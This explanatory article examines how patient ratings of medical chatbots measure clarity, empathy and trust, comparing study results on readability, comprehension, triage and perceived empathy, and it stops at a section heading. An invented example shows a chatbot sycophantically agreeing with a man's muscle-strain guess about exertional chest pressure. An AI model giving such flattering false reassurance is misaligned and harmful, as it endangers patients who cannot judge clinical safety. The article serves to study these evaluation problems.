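# Patient ratings of medical chatbots: measuring clarity, empathy and trust, and the risks of optimising for satisfaction

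## Who rates medical chatbots, and what they are asked

A patient-facing medical chatbot is a computer program that answers people's health questions directly, in ordinary language. Nearly all current ones run on a large language model, a system that learns from vast amounts of text to produce fluent answers to almost any question. One way to evaluate the answers is to have people rate how clear, caring and trustworthy they seem. Researchers use these ratings to compare chatbots with each other or with doctors. Developers can also use them in training, so that the next version produces more of whatever people rated highly. What a rating means depends on who gave it and exactly what they were asked.

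In a June survey of 3,488 people, 34% of US adults said they use chatbots for health, even if only rarely (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health*, Pew Research Center, 2026).

### Four uses

The most familiar case is the general chatbot, such as ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude. People ask it about rashes and blood tests as well as recipes, and no clinician sees the exchange.

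Symptom and triage tools have a narrower purpose. The user describes what is wrong, and the program suggests possible causes or how urgently to seek care (triage means sorting patients by urgency). A general chatbot may also end up doing triage, even if its makers didn't design it for that. In the Pew survey, 25% of adults said they use chatbots to work out what is causing their symptoms, and 15% to help decide whether to see a doctor.

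*A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (Tan, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) tested a tool inside the Google Health app that helps patients prepare for appointments. It gathers the patient's context, explains what is likely to happen at the visit, answers general health questions, suggests topics to raise and writes a summary. The clinician still makes the diagnosis.

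In the remaining use, the patient may never use a chatbot directly. The patient writes to the clinic, a language model drafts a friendly reply, and the clinician can review it before it goes out. *Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication*, a systematic review by Richter, Buszello and colleagues (2026), describes this arrangement. A patient who rates such a message is rating the joint work of the model and the clinician.

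### Satisfaction, experience and clinical quality

Health services researchers distinguish patient satisfaction, which is whether care met the patient's expectations, from patient experience, which is whether, or how often, particular things happened, such as a clinician explaining something clearly. *What Is Patient Experience?*, a guide from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ), draws this distinction. In chatbot studies, "satisfaction" usually means just one overall rating of an answer, a conversation or a tool on a five-point scale. Clinical quality is different from both satisfaction and experience. It covers whether the advice is correct, safe, complete and suited to the case, and someone has to judge that with medical knowledge or against a known answer.

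An invented case shows how much a patient's and a clinician's assessments of the same reply can differ. A man of 54 tells a chatbot that since yesterday he has felt pressure in his chest when he climbs the stairs, and that it goes away when he sits down. He moved a sofa at the weekend and thinks he pulled a muscle. The chatbot replies that this sounds uncomfortable, that a strained muscle is the likely cause, and that he should take ibuprofen, rest, and see a doctor if the pain is still there in a week. He is relieved, but a clinician who reads the exchange recognises that new chest pressure that comes with effort and eases with rest is the classic pattern of angina. Angina means the heart muscle is short of blood, and it can precede a heart attack, so he needs urgent assessment.

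| Measure | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction | Overall, how satisfied were you with this answer? | Patient: 5 of 5 |
| Experience | Did the chatbot explain things in a way you could follow? | Patient: yes |
| Perceived accuracy | How correct did the answer seem? | Patient: 5 of 5 |
| Comprehension | What should you do now, and when should you see a doctor? | Patient repeats the advice correctly |
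| Clinical quality | Is this advice safe for someone with these symptoms? | Clinician: unsafe |

Nobody in the table answered their own question wrongly. The man was satisfied and understood what he read. His score for correctness was sincere too, but he had no way to check whether the answer was correct. The chatbot gave him false reassurance and agreed with his own guess. Researchers call language models' tendency to agree with users sycophancy. Even if he turned out to have pulled a muscle, the clinician's verdict would stand, because nobody could have ruled out a heart problem from the facts in the conversation.

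Patients are good judges of the parts of care they know about first-hand. AHRQ describes them as the best source on some parts of care, and sometimes the only one. They can say whether they felt heard and, usually, whether an explanation made sense to them, although people can believe they have understood when they have not. Patients and their families can also spot some medical errors. One comment AHRQ quotes is from a parent who knew about their son's documented allergy to a drug he was given when he left hospital.

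A diagnosis is harder for patients to check, because doing so takes knowledge they came to the chatbot to get. KFF (2026), a US health-policy research organisation, found in a May poll that 44% of adults were not confident they could tell true from false health information from a chatbot. People who used AI for health at least monthly were more likely to be confident (69%, against 51% of those who used it occasionally or never). The poll did not test skill, so the regular users may be better at spotting errors or may only feel that they are.

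### Questionnaires from human care

Much of the thinking behind chatbot ratings comes from decades of surveys about doctors. The Patient Satisfaction Questionnaire dates from 1976 and originally had 80 items, according to RAND's *The structure of patient satisfaction with outpatient medical care*. A later version has 50 items, and the short form, the PSQ-18, has 18 and takes three or four minutes. The PSQ-18 covers general satisfaction, technical quality, interpersonal manner, communication, cost, time spent with the doctor and access to care.

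Patients respond to statements on a scale from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree". Two examples are "Doctors are good about explaining the reason for medical tests" and "Sometimes doctors make me wonder if their diagnosis is correct." Agreement with the second signals dissatisfaction, so the scorer reverses it and then averages the items within each subscale, following the rules in Georgetown University's *Health Care Satisfaction*. The questionnaire mixes favourable and unfavourable statements because some people agree with any statement. *Defining and measuring patient satisfaction with medical care* (1983), which describes an earlier 55-item version, explains that balanced scales control for this. Somebody who strongly agrees with one favourable and one unfavourable statement scores 5 and 1, for an average of 3, the middle of the scale.

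The statement about diagnosis belongs to the "technical quality" subscale, but it measures only perceived accuracy, meaning the patient's confidence in the diagnosis. The man with chest pressure would have given his chatbot full marks on it. Other parts of the questionnaire fit chatbots badly because a free program that is always available and never hurries anyone will do well on cost, access and time, whatever advice it gives.

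AHRQ launched the CAHPS programme (Consumer Assessment of Healthcare Providers and Systems) in October 1995 in response to dissatisfaction with existing patient satisfaction surveys. According to AHRQ's *The CAHPS Program*, those surveys differed between sponsors, often changed from year to year, and gave no usable information on what had happened during care. CAHPS surveys therefore focus on what happened. Fry's presentation for AHRQ, *What Is Patient Experience and How Does CAHPS Measure It?*, associates experience with frequency scales and satisfaction with rating scales, and describes experience as the objective assessment. A typical frequency question, quoted by Medical Xpress (2018), is "How often did doctors listen carefully to you?", with answers from "always" to "never".

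Calling that question "objective" slightly overstates it, since "carefully" is still the patient's opinion. But tying the answer to an event helps. A chatbot version might be "Did the chatbot ask about your other symptoms before it suggested a cause?" The man with chest pressure would have had to answer no, which would have been more informative to the developers than his rating of five.

### Frameworks written for chatbots

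Newer frameworks list the qualities that evaluators should look for in a chatbot's answers. QUEST, by Tam and colleagues, is named after its headings: quality of information, understanding and reasoning, expression style and persona, safety and harm, and trust and confidence. Abbasian and colleagues group their measures under accuracy, trustworthiness, empathy and performance, which covers technical matters such as the computing power a chatbot needs. Both frameworks include some qualities that patients can report and others that only experts can assess.

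Both also came out of earlier literature. Huang, Cecil and colleagues (2026), in *Factors Shaping Trust and Satisfaction With AI Medical Chatbots*, object that such frameworks rest on little evidence from users, so nobody knows whether the listed qualities are the ones that matter to patients or whether patients understand the terms in the same way. To find out, they built a rating form for parents and other caregivers. They started with more than 20 qualities from earlier work, including QUEST, and removed those that require medical expertise to judge, such as agreement with clinical guidelines and how much harm an answer might do.

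Next they tried the rest on 40 caregivers and checked for overlap using the variance inflation factor, which measures how well the other ratings predict a given one. Several qualities scored above 5, meaning that the other ratings accounted for more than 80% of their variation. "Trust" and "credibility" were nearly the same, as were "style" and "readability", so the team merged each pair. Eight qualities remained: accuracy, clarity, comprehensiveness, credibility, empathy or warmth, readability or style, thoroughness and usefulness. The form defines accuracy as "perceived correctness", clarity as "the ease of understanding the medical content and reasoning in the response", and credibility as "how believable and trustworthy the response appears".

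That last definition makes clear that a high accuracy score means an answer looked right to caregivers, but a headline can easily omit this. The questions about harm were removed because caregivers could not have answered them, so a form suited to lay raters leaves out safety by design.

### The raters

The person who asked the question knows the situation best and has the most at stake. Tan and colleagues asked such people five questions straight after the conversation: how prepared they felt, how confident they were about what to ask, how confident they were about making the most of the appointment, how satisfied they were with the tool, and how likely they were to use it again. The team analysed 866 conversations but received survey responses for 460, and people who gave up halfway may well have been less pleased than those who stayed to fill in the form. Respondents also gave their ratings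 before the appointment, when they could not yet know how useful the preparation would be.

Many studies use proxy raters, who score an answer on behalf of the patient. Huang and colleagues recruited 191 caregivers through Prolific, a website that pays research participants, and each rated six answers to questions about common childhood infections. As real caregivers, they were better proxies than most, but they were rating answers to prepared questions rather than to their own concerns. Other studies use people further removed. In the ten studies that Richter and colleagues reviewed, participants ranged from patients with chronic conditions to health professionals and members of the public. A claim that "patients prefer" a chatbot's answers needs checking against who gave the ratings.

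Patient actors can also rate medical chatbots. Medical schools have long employed them to play a scripted illness so that examiners can watch students handle it, and the same method works for chatbots. An actor can present an identical case to several systems and judge each conversation as a participant. But the actor is not ill or frightened, and may know the diagnosis from the script.

Clinicians can make two kinds of judgement about a chatbot's answers, and researchers do not always state which they asked for. Clinicians draw on their training to judge whether an answer is safe, but when they judge whether it is caring, they are proxy raters guessing how a patient would feel. Tan and colleagues asked clinicians only for medical judgements. Three primary care doctors, who did not know the study design or which model they were reading, scored 272 completed conversations for safety, appropriateness,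 comprehensiveness and fit with the patient's circumstances.

On average, patients and clinicians both favoured the purpose-built tool over a plain chatbot running on the same model. Patients were more often satisfied with it (74.0% against 62.0%), and clinicians more often found its preparation comprehensive (67.2% against 50.6%). Within individual conversations, though, the patient's scores and the clinician's were not significantly correlated. The researchers were testing for a correlation stronger than 0.30, on a scale where 0 is no relation and 1 a perfect one, so they could have missed a weaker link. Safety scores were also high for every version of the tool, so there were too few unsafe conversations to show whether patients would have noticed them.

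Language models can also act as judges. A researcher gives the model a conversation and a list of criteria, and it returns a score. The low cost makes it possible to score thousands of conversations, more than any panel of doctors could read. But the judge may share the faults of the system it is scoring, such as a bias towards long, confident answers, so its scores need checking against human ones. Tan and colleagues used a language model for the more limited task of flagging conversations about conditions that their study excluded, and clinicians reviewed every flag.

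### Reliability and validity

A measure is reliable if it gives much the same result when nothing relevant has changed. Researchers can test this by asking the same person twice, checking whether different raters agree, or checking whether items meant to measure one quality rise and fall together (internal consistency). *The Patient Satisfaction Questionnaire Short Form (PSQ-18)* (Marshall and Hays, 1994) reports generally adequate internal consistency for the 18-item form. In the visit-preparation study, only one of the three clinicians rated each conversation, so the scores cannot show how often two clinicians would have agreed.

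Many chatbot studies measure a quality with a single question. This is quick, but misreading one word can shift the score. Over several questions, such errors tend to cancel out. If any two questions about the same quality correlate at 0.4, the reliability of the average of *k* questions is 0.4*k* / (1 + 0.4(*k* − 1)), by the Spearman–Brown formula, a standard result in test theory. That is 0.4 for one question and 0.87 for ten. This gain in reliability is the argument for longer instruments such as the ten-item CARE scale for empathy or the TAIGHA scale for trust in AI health advice.

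Asking more questions does not help if everyone gives the top answer to all of them. Medical Xpress reports that most people do this in surveys about doctors, and fewer than 5% choose the bottom option. The researchers it quotes conclude that such a scale can identify the "highly disgruntled" but cannot distinguish a barely acceptable visit from an excellent one. Chatbot users may be just as lenient. In the Pew survey, only 5% of people who use chatbots for health called the information "not too" or "not at all" helpful, although many who found it useless have presumably stopped using chatbots for health.

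A score is valid if it measures what it is supposed to measure. A bathroom scale that always reads five kilos too heavy is reliable but not valid. Similarly, if a thousand patients gave the chest-pain answer a five today and another five next week, their ratings would be a sound measure of satisfaction but would not show whether the answer was safe. To test validity, a researcher needs something outside the rating to compare it with. For accuracy, that is a clinician's judgement or a known diagnosis. Empathy here means how an answer comes across, so there is little to compare the rating with beyond the impression itself. Clarity is easier to check because researchers can ask readers to explain the answer back.

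## Measuring clarity

Researchers use "clarity" for four things: how easy a text is to read according to a formula, how clear readers find it, what they can correctly recall or explain afterwards, and whether they then do the right thing. The man with chest pressure got a short answer in plain words, found it clear and could repeat it, but following it would have kept him at home with what may have been angina.

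### Readability formulas

The Flesch–Kincaid grade level estimates how many years of US schooling a reader needs to follow a text. A program can work it out from counts of words, sentences and syllables, using the formula that Barone, Di Serio and colleagues (2026), in *Can "AI" be a Doctor?*, give:

grade = 0.39 × (words per sentence) + 11.8 × (syllables per word) − 15.59

A Flesch-Kincaid score of 8 means that an eighth-grader, aged 13 or 14, should manage the text. The advice "Chest pain that stops when you rest is safe. You do not need to see a doctor" has 2 sentences, 17 words and 18 syllables, so its grade is 0.39 × 8.5 + 11.8 × 1.06 − 15.59, or about 0.2. A child who has just started school could read it, but following it could kill someone. Moving "not" to the first sentence makes the advice sensible: "Chest pain that stops when you rest is not safe. You do need to see a doctor."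 The score is still 0.2 because the numbers of sentences, words and syllables are the same.

The formula is also a rough guide to difficulty. It rates "sepsis" as easier than "tomorrow" because "sepsis" has two syllables and "tomorrow" has three. Because the formula uses averages, a 900-word reply can get the same grade as a 90-word one.

For *Comparison of Emotional Content in Text Responses From Physicians and AI Chatbots* (2026), Burns, Bice and colleagues took 100 questions that physicians had answered on iCliniq, a telehealth website, and put them to two chatbots in May 2025. The chatbots ran on GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, which newer models have since replaced.

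| | Average words | Flesch–Kincaid grade |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 194 | 9.2 |
| ChatGPT | 477 | 9.9 |
| Gemini | 889 | 11.3 |

All the differences were statistically significant. ChatGPT wrote more than twice as much as the physicians, but its reading level was less than one grade higher. No source in the table met the usual advice for patient materials, which Burns and colleagues give as sixth grade or below (American Medical Association) or eighth grade or below (National Institutes of Health, NIH).

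The physicians' replies were shorter partly because their first reply was often a list of questions, as at the start of a consultation, whereas the chatbots usually went straight to possible causes. The researchers did not check whether the chatbots' extra detail was correct, so the comparison cannot show whether patients benefited from the longer replies.

Barone and colleagues tested newer models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and found much harder text. On 50 questions from NIH websites, GPT-5 averaged grade 16.9, against 11.5 for the official answers. But they had instructed it to write "in a formal, scientific tone, in the third person", which few patients would ask for. When told instead to use short sentences and common words and to aim for a lower Flesch–Kincaid score, GPT-5 averaged 10.0. The researchers call this their "empathy" prompt, although it is mostly a request for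 plain language. Their figures are good evidence that a chatbot's reading level follows its instructions, but they are a poor guide to how it writes when a patient simply types a question.

A checklist can cover some of what a formula leaves out. AHRQ publishes one called the Patient Education Materials Assessment Tool (PEMAT). A rater reads a list of statements about a leaflet or web page, scores each 1 for "agree" or 0 for "disagree", and skips any that do not apply. The final score is the percentage of available points, so 12 points from 15 applicable items is 80%.

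PEMAT gives two such scores. Understandability includes everyday language, explained medical terms and sensible organisation. Actionability covers whether the material identifies something the reader can do and breaks it into explicit steps. The reply about the strained muscle would score well on actionability because it gave the man explicit steps, but PEMAT does not measure whether they are the right ones.

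### The reader's impression

Asking readers is the quickest way to find out whether an answer is clear. Barone and colleagues had patients rate the statement "The response was easy to understand" from 1 to 5, without telling them who or what had written each answer. Medical professionals separately rated clinical accuracy. The table gives the results for GPT-5 on the NIH questions and on 50 questions from online consultations with doctors. In the "rewritten" rows, GPT-5 edited the human answer rather than writing its own.

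| Answer | Flesch–Kincaid grade | Patients: easy to understand | Experts: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIH: human | 11.5 | 2.10 | 5.00 |
| NIH: GPT-5, formal | 16.9 | 3.20 | 4.00 |
| NIH: GPT-5, plain | 10.0 | 3.50 | 4.00 |
| NIH: rewritten | 10.3 | 4.40 | 4.00 |
| Consultation: human | 12.5 | 4.70 | 5.00 |
| Consultation: GPT-5, formal | 17.6 | 4.80 | 4.50 |
| Consultation: GPT-5, plain | 13.1 | 4.90 | 3.50 |
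| Consultation: rewritten | 10.7 | 4.98 | 3.00 |

On the NIH questions, patients found GPT-5's formal answers easier than the human ones, even though they score more than five grades higher on the readability formula. Something other than sentence length and syllables, which the formula measures, must have driven the patients' ratings.

For the consultations, the answers that patients found easiest got the lowest accuracy scores from experts, but this result deserves less weight than it seems to. The rewritten answers had a mean score of 3.00 and a standard deviation of 2.83, which on a five-point scale can only come from two scores, a 1 and a 5. One expert apparently thought the answers were accurate, while the other thought they were very inaccurate.

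*Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026) suggests something similar, also with few raters. Ten laypeople rated all the models favourably and gave them similar scores. The ChatGPT answers that five physicians scored as more accurate and complete tended to be harder for the laypeople to understand. This would make sense if a complete answer needs more exceptions and conditions, but ten people with an average age of about 25 are not enough to settle it.

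### Tested comprehension

Clinicians use a method called teach-back to check whether a patient has understood. They ask the patient to explain in their own words what they are going to do and why. If something is missing or wrong, the clinician explains it again differently and repeats the question. Researchers can turn this into a test by listing the points a reader should come away with and counting how many appear in the reader's explanation. If they take the text away first, the test also measures recall.

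Useful open-ended answers are hard to collect from paid online participants. In a pilot study at Google for *LLM-based Text Simplification and its Effect on User Comprehension and Cognitive Load*, Guidroz, Ardila and colleagues (2025) found that many such answers were too brief to be useful, possibly because people on survey platforms want to finish quickly. For the main study they used multiple-choice questions with five options, where guessing would score 20%.

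In a randomised study, 4,563 people read original texts, versions simplified by Gemini 1.5 Flash, or both. The 31 texts ranged from law to biomedical research, and people were not tested on subjects in which they had a background. With the text in view, simplification raised the proportion of correct answers from 44.3% to 48.2%. The gain was much larger for the biomedical papers, at 14.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.7 to 20.6). Scores fell by up to about 9 points when readers could not look back at the text, but simplification still helped.

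This is unusually solid evidence that simplifying medical text can help people understand it. Readers of the simplified versions still got more than half the answers wrong, but their ratings of ease rose by 0.33 points on a five-point scale, and they were more confident in their answers.

The people who feel they understand may not be the ones who do. In *ReLay*, Chan, Han and colleagues (2026) had 50 people without medical training each read six summaries of medical evidence. Experts had written three of them in plain language. For each of the other three, participants first put questions to a chatbot running on GPT-5.2, which then wrote a summary based on those questions. After each summary, participants took a comprehension test and rated the summary's quality, including how simple and well explained it was.

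The personalised summaries did better on both measures, with average comprehension scores of 9.83 against 9.03. But in both formats, people who rated a summary higher were no more likely to have understood it (no correlation was stronger than 0.08). The study had 50 participants, and many got perfect scores on the personalised summaries, so it could have missed a modest link between ratings and comprehension, but it should have detected a strong one.

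Chan and colleagues also cite an earlier comparison, *Are LLM-generated plain language summaries truly understandable?* (Guo, Sohn and colleagues, 2025). Readers gave summaries by language models and by people similar ratings, but understood the human ones better. Together, these studies are a good reason not to report a clarity rating as a measure of understanding.

A comprehension test can miss errors in the text because its answer key usually comes from that text. For example, the man with chest pressure would have passed teach-back easily.

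### Acting on the answer

Researchers can test whether an answer leads to the right decision only in cases where they know what that decision is. Kopka, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Technology-supported self-triage decision making*, used 27 descriptions of symptoms that real patients had written while deciding whether to seek care. In March 2024 they gave one description to each of 600 people in Germany and asked whether they would go to the emergency room or call an ambulance, see a doctor, or treat the symptoms themselves. Participants then saw advice from either ChatGPT or Ada, a dedicated symptom checker, and chose again.

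| Correct decisions | Before advice | After advice |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 54.8% | 54.2% |
| Ada | 53.2% | 64.5% |

Ada had solved 19 of the 27 cases (70%) when researchers used it directly, so its users got fairly close to its own level. ChatGPT's users did not improve. Most of them (249 of 299) kept their first choice. Of the other 50, 39 switched to more urgent care and 11 to less urgent care.

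The overall figure for ChatGPT combines opposite changes. Correct decisions fell from 16.3% to 8.1% for symptoms that people could safely treat at home. They rose from 68.2% to 90.9% for emergencies, although there were too few emergency cases for the rise to be statistically significant. Pushing people towards caution wastes appointments, but the man with chest pressure needed that push.

Interviews with 24 other people suggest why good information did not lead to good decisions. Some felt overwhelmed by the number of possible diagnoses. One participant was fairly sure the symptoms were not urgent, but became confused because ChatGPT listed the worst possibilities first. Others dismissed the advice as generic because it ignored details they had given. A readability formula would miss all of these failures of clarity.

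A chatbot's accuracy also matters, because one that is only slightly more accurate than the person it advises cannot help much, however clearly it explains itself. In the studies reviewed in *Accuracy of online symptom assessment applications, large language models, and laypeople*, average accuracy ranged from 57.8% to 70.0% for language models working alone and from 47.3% to 62.4% for laypeople alone.

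ChatGPT has changed a lot since March 2024, but newer versions can still give bad triage advice. *CARE-Bench* (2026) cites a test by Ramaswamy and colleagues (2026) in which ChatGPT Health recommended too little urgency in 51.6% of clear emergencies and too much in 64.8% of cases suited to home care. The test measured only the advice, and a user who perfectly understood wrong advice would still have been misled.

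Participants in the trial by Kopka and colleagues read a fixed answer to a full description of the symptoms, whereas real users have to describe their symptoms themselves. According to *How sensitive do we want AI to be?* (2026), some type single words or change the subject without explanation. The model answers with whatever it can find, and the user, who may be frightened, has to sort through the answer and judge how urgent the problem is. The paper argues that models should ask clarifying questions, because patients often do not know which missing fact would change the advice.

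*CARE-Bench* gives the example of a user who writes only "I feel dizzy." If the user then mentions weakness on one side of the body, they need emergency care. If they had skipped a meal and recovered quickly, with no warning signs, brief self-care advice might be enough. Even a well-written reply to the opening message cannot make clear what to do, because the right action depends on details the user has not yet given.

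People seem to accept a chatbot's clarifying questions. In *Towards Better Health Conversations* (2025), 130 participants preferred a chatbot that asked for context over the model it was built from, and interviews showed that they valued the questions even when these delayed the answer by several turns. These findings concern preference and do not show whether the preferred chatbot leads to better decisions.

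Even the better studies do not measure what people actually do. Participants in the German trial chose an option on a screen for symptoms they did not have. The scoping review *Mapping applications and evaluations of LLM-enabled AI chatbots for health purposes* found the same limitation in experiments on whether people follow a chatbot's advice, which relied largely on participants' stated intentions.

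### What simplification leaves out

One easy way to simplify medical text is to delete the difficult parts, which are often the exceptions, the rarer risks and words such as "may". An example from Barone and colleagues shows that a reader would hardly notice the omission. In response to a question about the side effects of ibuprofen, the human answer mentions ulcers, especially at high doses or over long periods. GPT-5's answer, from the version without instructions to write simply, is easy to follow and reassuring. It mentions mild stomach discomfort, nausea and dizziness, calls them usually temporary, and suggests seeing a doctor if they persist, but it omits ulcers.

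Researchers can look for such losses by comparing texts claim by claim. Guidroz and colleagues had a language model split each original into separate claims, find the matching passage in the simplified version, and add up penalties. The penalty was 2 points for a missing claim or lost nuance, 1 for lost specificity, and 4 for a false addition. This method is far more informative than a readability score, but the penalties do not depend on medical importance. A missing warning about a drug allergy would receive the same penalty as a missing remark about the drug's history.

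Simplifying text can also introduce errors. *FactPICO* (2024) found a trade-off between simplicity and factual accuracy in summaries of medical evidence by older models. GPT-4 and Llama-2 added more false information than Alpaca. Chan and colleagues found a related problem with newer models. When GPT-5.2 adapted its summaries to a reader's profile, the share of its added explanations that an automated check could verify against medical abstracts fell from 64% to 51%. The check used only five extracts per claim, so some unverified explanations may well have been true.

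Patients can sometimes spot a false statement because it contradicts something else they know, but an omission offers no such contradiction. *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (2026) gives the example of an answer that describes a drug's benefits but leaves out a dangerous interaction. Language models cannot yet dependably make up for patients' lack of expertise. When the researchers asked models to tell complete answers from incomplete ones, the models scored between 0.49 and 0.66, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. If the models were set to catch 90% of the incomplete answers, clinicians would still have to read more than 90% of all the answers.

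## Measuring empathy

Ratings of perceived empathy measure how understanding and caring an answer seems, so a chatbot can score highly without feeling anything. Raters may also define empathy differently. Laypeople tend to define a clinician's empathy by the quality of the whole relationship, whereas physicians give relatively more weight to their own emotions, as Ruben, Blanch-Hartigan and Hall explain in *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) “Empathy”?* (2025).

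### Three ways to score the same answer

The quickest measure is a single question. In *Comparing Physician and Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Responses to Patient Questions*, Ayers, Poliak and colleagues (2023) asked health professionals to rate "the empathy or bedside manner provided" on a five-point scale from "not empathetic" to "very empathetic", leaving each rater to decide what counts as empathy.

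The Consultation and Relational Empathy (CARE) Measure is a ten-question survey developed by Stewart Mercer and colleagues at the universities of Glasgow and Edinburgh. Patients complete it themselves to rate a one-to-one consultation with a clinician (CARE Measure website). They score each question from 1 (poor) to 5 (excellent), so totals run from 10 to 50. According to the University of Edinburgh (2024), the measure has been used in more than 3,000 general practice consultations in richer and poorer parts of the west of Scotland.

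The first six questions are mainly about feelings: whether the doctor put the patient at ease, let them tell their story, listened, took an interest in them as a whole person, understood their concerns and showed compassion. The other four cover being positive, explaining clearly, helping the patient take control and agreeing a plan. *Assessment of empathy by simulated patients* reports a Cronbach's alpha of 0.93 for CARE, out of a maximum of 1, which indicates high internal consistency.

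CARE covers more than empathy in the everyday sense, since its item "explaining things clearly" is about clarity. UC San Diego's notes on the scale define "being positive" as being "honest but not negative" about the patient's problems. The man with chest pressure could tell that his chatbot was positive, but he couldn't tell that it was too positive given his symptoms.

The third method is coding. Trained readers look for particular features, such as reassurance or validation (telling someone that their worry makes sense), and count them or grade how strong they are.

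An exchange from Ayers and colleagues shows what each method detects. Someone who had swallowed a toothpick asked about the risk of dying. ChatGPT replied that it was natural to be concerned and that the person's fear was understandable, but that serious harm was highly unlikely and that without symptoms it was "safe to assume" the toothpick had passed through. A doctor wrote a shorter reply, saying that the toothpick had probably reached the intestines, that many people have no trouble, and that a stomach ache would be a reason to go to an emergency room and mention the toothpick.

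| Method | ChatGPT's answer | Doctor's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Single question | 4.33 of 5 | 2.00 of 5 |
| CARE | Probably no valid score | Probably no valid score |
| Coding | Validation and repeated reassurance | Some reassurance, no validation |

The scores in the first row are averages from three health professionals. The other rows illustrate the two methods using the text. CARE allows a patient to mark at most two questions as not applicable, but one written reply to a stranger gives little basis for judging whether the writer listened, let the patient tell their story or made a plan with them.

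Coders record reassurance whether or not the facts justify it. For example, they would count "safe to assume" in ChatGPT's answer about a swallowed toothpick as reassuring. But a lack of symptoms does not show that the toothpick has left the body, and the answer itself mentions that a toothpick can puncture the digestive tract.

### The first comparison

Ayers and colleagues took 195 exchanges from r/AskDocs, a Reddit forum where volunteers answer medical questions from the public and moderators check the volunteers' credentials. In December 2022, they pasted each question into a fresh session of ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5. Three health professionals rated the volunteer's and the chatbot's answers to each question without being told which was which.

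ChatGPT's answers averaged 3.65 out of 5 for empathy, and the doctors' answers averaged 2.15. The raters preferred ChatGPT's answer in 78.6% of 585 evaluations. They also rated 45.1% of its answers "empathetic" or better, against 4.6% of the doctors' answers, which is the source of the widely repeated figure of "9.8 times". That ratio is so high partly because hardly any of the doctors' answers reached the cut-off. The 1.5-point gap between the averages is a better guide to the difference, which is still large.

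No patients took part in the study, and the raters were also co-authors. Nobody had validated the empathy question. The raters considered accuracy as part of quality but did not check it separately.

### Fifteen studies

By November 2024, enough studies had compared the empathy of chatbots and healthcare professionals for their results to be combined. In *AI chatbots versus human healthcare professionals*, Howcroft, Bennett-Weston and colleagues (2025) found 15 such studies, all but one from 2024. In 13, at least one chatbot scored significantly higher for empathy than the professionals. The two exceptions were both in dermatology.

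Howcroft and colleagues could pool results from thirteen studies, which gave a standardised mean difference of 0.87 in favour of chatbots (95% confidence interval 0.54 to 1.20). This statistic divides the gap between two average scores by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely scores are spread, so that results from different scales can be compared. The team describes 0.87 as roughly two points on a ten-point scale.

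A standardised mean difference of 0.87 means that if someone picked one chatbot answer and one professional's answer at random, the chatbot's would seem more empathic about 73% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. This assumes that both sets of scores are normally distributed with equal spread, so the probability is Φ(0.87/√2) ≈ 0.73, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

The average conceals very different results:

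| Setting | Standardised mean difference |
|---|---|
| Patient complaints | 2.08 |
| General questions on Reddit (Ayers and colleagues) | 1.91 |
| Mental health questions on social media | 0.97 |
| Outpatient reception | 0.79 |
| Messages to an internal medicine clinic | 0.48 |
| Questions about lupus | 0.23 |
| Questions to neurologists | 0.15 |
| Dermatology | −0.99 |

About 97% of the variation in results came from differences between the studies rather than chance (the I² statistic), so 0.87 is a poor prediction for any particular clinic.

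Fourteen of the 15 studies used unvalidated measures, most often a single question. The exception was the neurology study, which used CARE and found the smallest advantage for a chatbot, 1.38 points on a scale from 10 to 50. The gap might be smaller with a more careful measure, but the study covered only four patient emails.

How empathy is measured can also change the result. One of the dermatology studies counted phrases in transcripts. Clinicians used more empathic language in total, but Google's Med-PaLM 2, a model built for medical questions, used more expressions of compassion. The model would have scored higher if the study had counted only compassion.

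Every study assessed text, and none of the raters had asked the questions themselves. Most were health professionals, students or other proxy raters. All the pooled results came from GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, which are now old models. *Development and Pilot Evaluation of a Standardized and Accessible Rubric (OMNI)* compared GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro with Reddit replies from people tagged as physicians. Assessors again rated the physicians' replies less favourably on empathy, although they also rated GPT-5 below Gemini. The chatbots' advantage seems to persist in newer models, but this test still relied on forum replies.

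### Who readers think wrote it

Raters in most of these studies did not know who had written an answer, but a patient usually will. Ruben and colleagues separated the effect of the words from the effect of the stated author. They took 65 of the questions from Ayers and colleagues, each with a physician's answer and a chatbot's answer, and recruited participants online. Each participant imagined being the patient and read one question and one answer, which was labelled as written by either a physician or a chatbot. The label was true in two of the four combinations of author and label.

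The analysis included 1,454 people. All ratings ran from 1 to 5.

| Rating | Chatbot's answer, labelled chatbot | Chatbot's answer, labelled physician | Physician's answer, labelled chatbot | Physician's answer, labelled physician |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 3.30 | 3.65 | 2.33 | 2.58 |
| Quality | 3.94 | 4.19 | 3.10 | 3.22 |
| Trust | 3.58 | 3.94 | 2.76 | 3.12 |

The wording of an answer affected its empathy rating more than the label saying who wrote it. Under the same label, the chatbot's answers scored about one point higher for empathy than the physicians' answers. Telling people that a physician had written an answer added 0.35 points to the chatbot's answers and 0.25 to the physicians' own. Chatbot answers that participants believed were written by a physician therefore scored highest.

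The researchers recruited 2,484 people but dropped those who failed an attention check, could not summarise the question or misremembered the stated author. This left 476 people in the groups told the author was a chatbot, about half the 978 in the groups told it was a physician. If the exclusions fell more heavily on one label, the remaining groups may not be fully comparable, which would affect the estimate of the label effect more than the large difference between the texts.

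Ruben and colleagues call it an ethical imperative to tell patients when an AI wrote a message, even though this may make the message seem less caring. A clinic could therefore raise its ratings by letting patients assume that a doctor wrote every message. Ruben and colleagues also cite an experiment in which people received replies to their own messages. Those who got AI replies felt more heard than those who got human replies when they did not know the source, but people felt less heard when they learned that the writer was an AI than when they learned it was a human.

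Raters may recognise a chatbot's answers even when the source is hidden. In *Human vs. artificial intelligence*, a comparison of advice about medicines, three evaluators with different levels of expertise correctly identified 69, 70 and 70 of the 70 chatbot answers. Scores from a blinded study may therefore still reflect raters' opinions of AI.

### When every rating rises together

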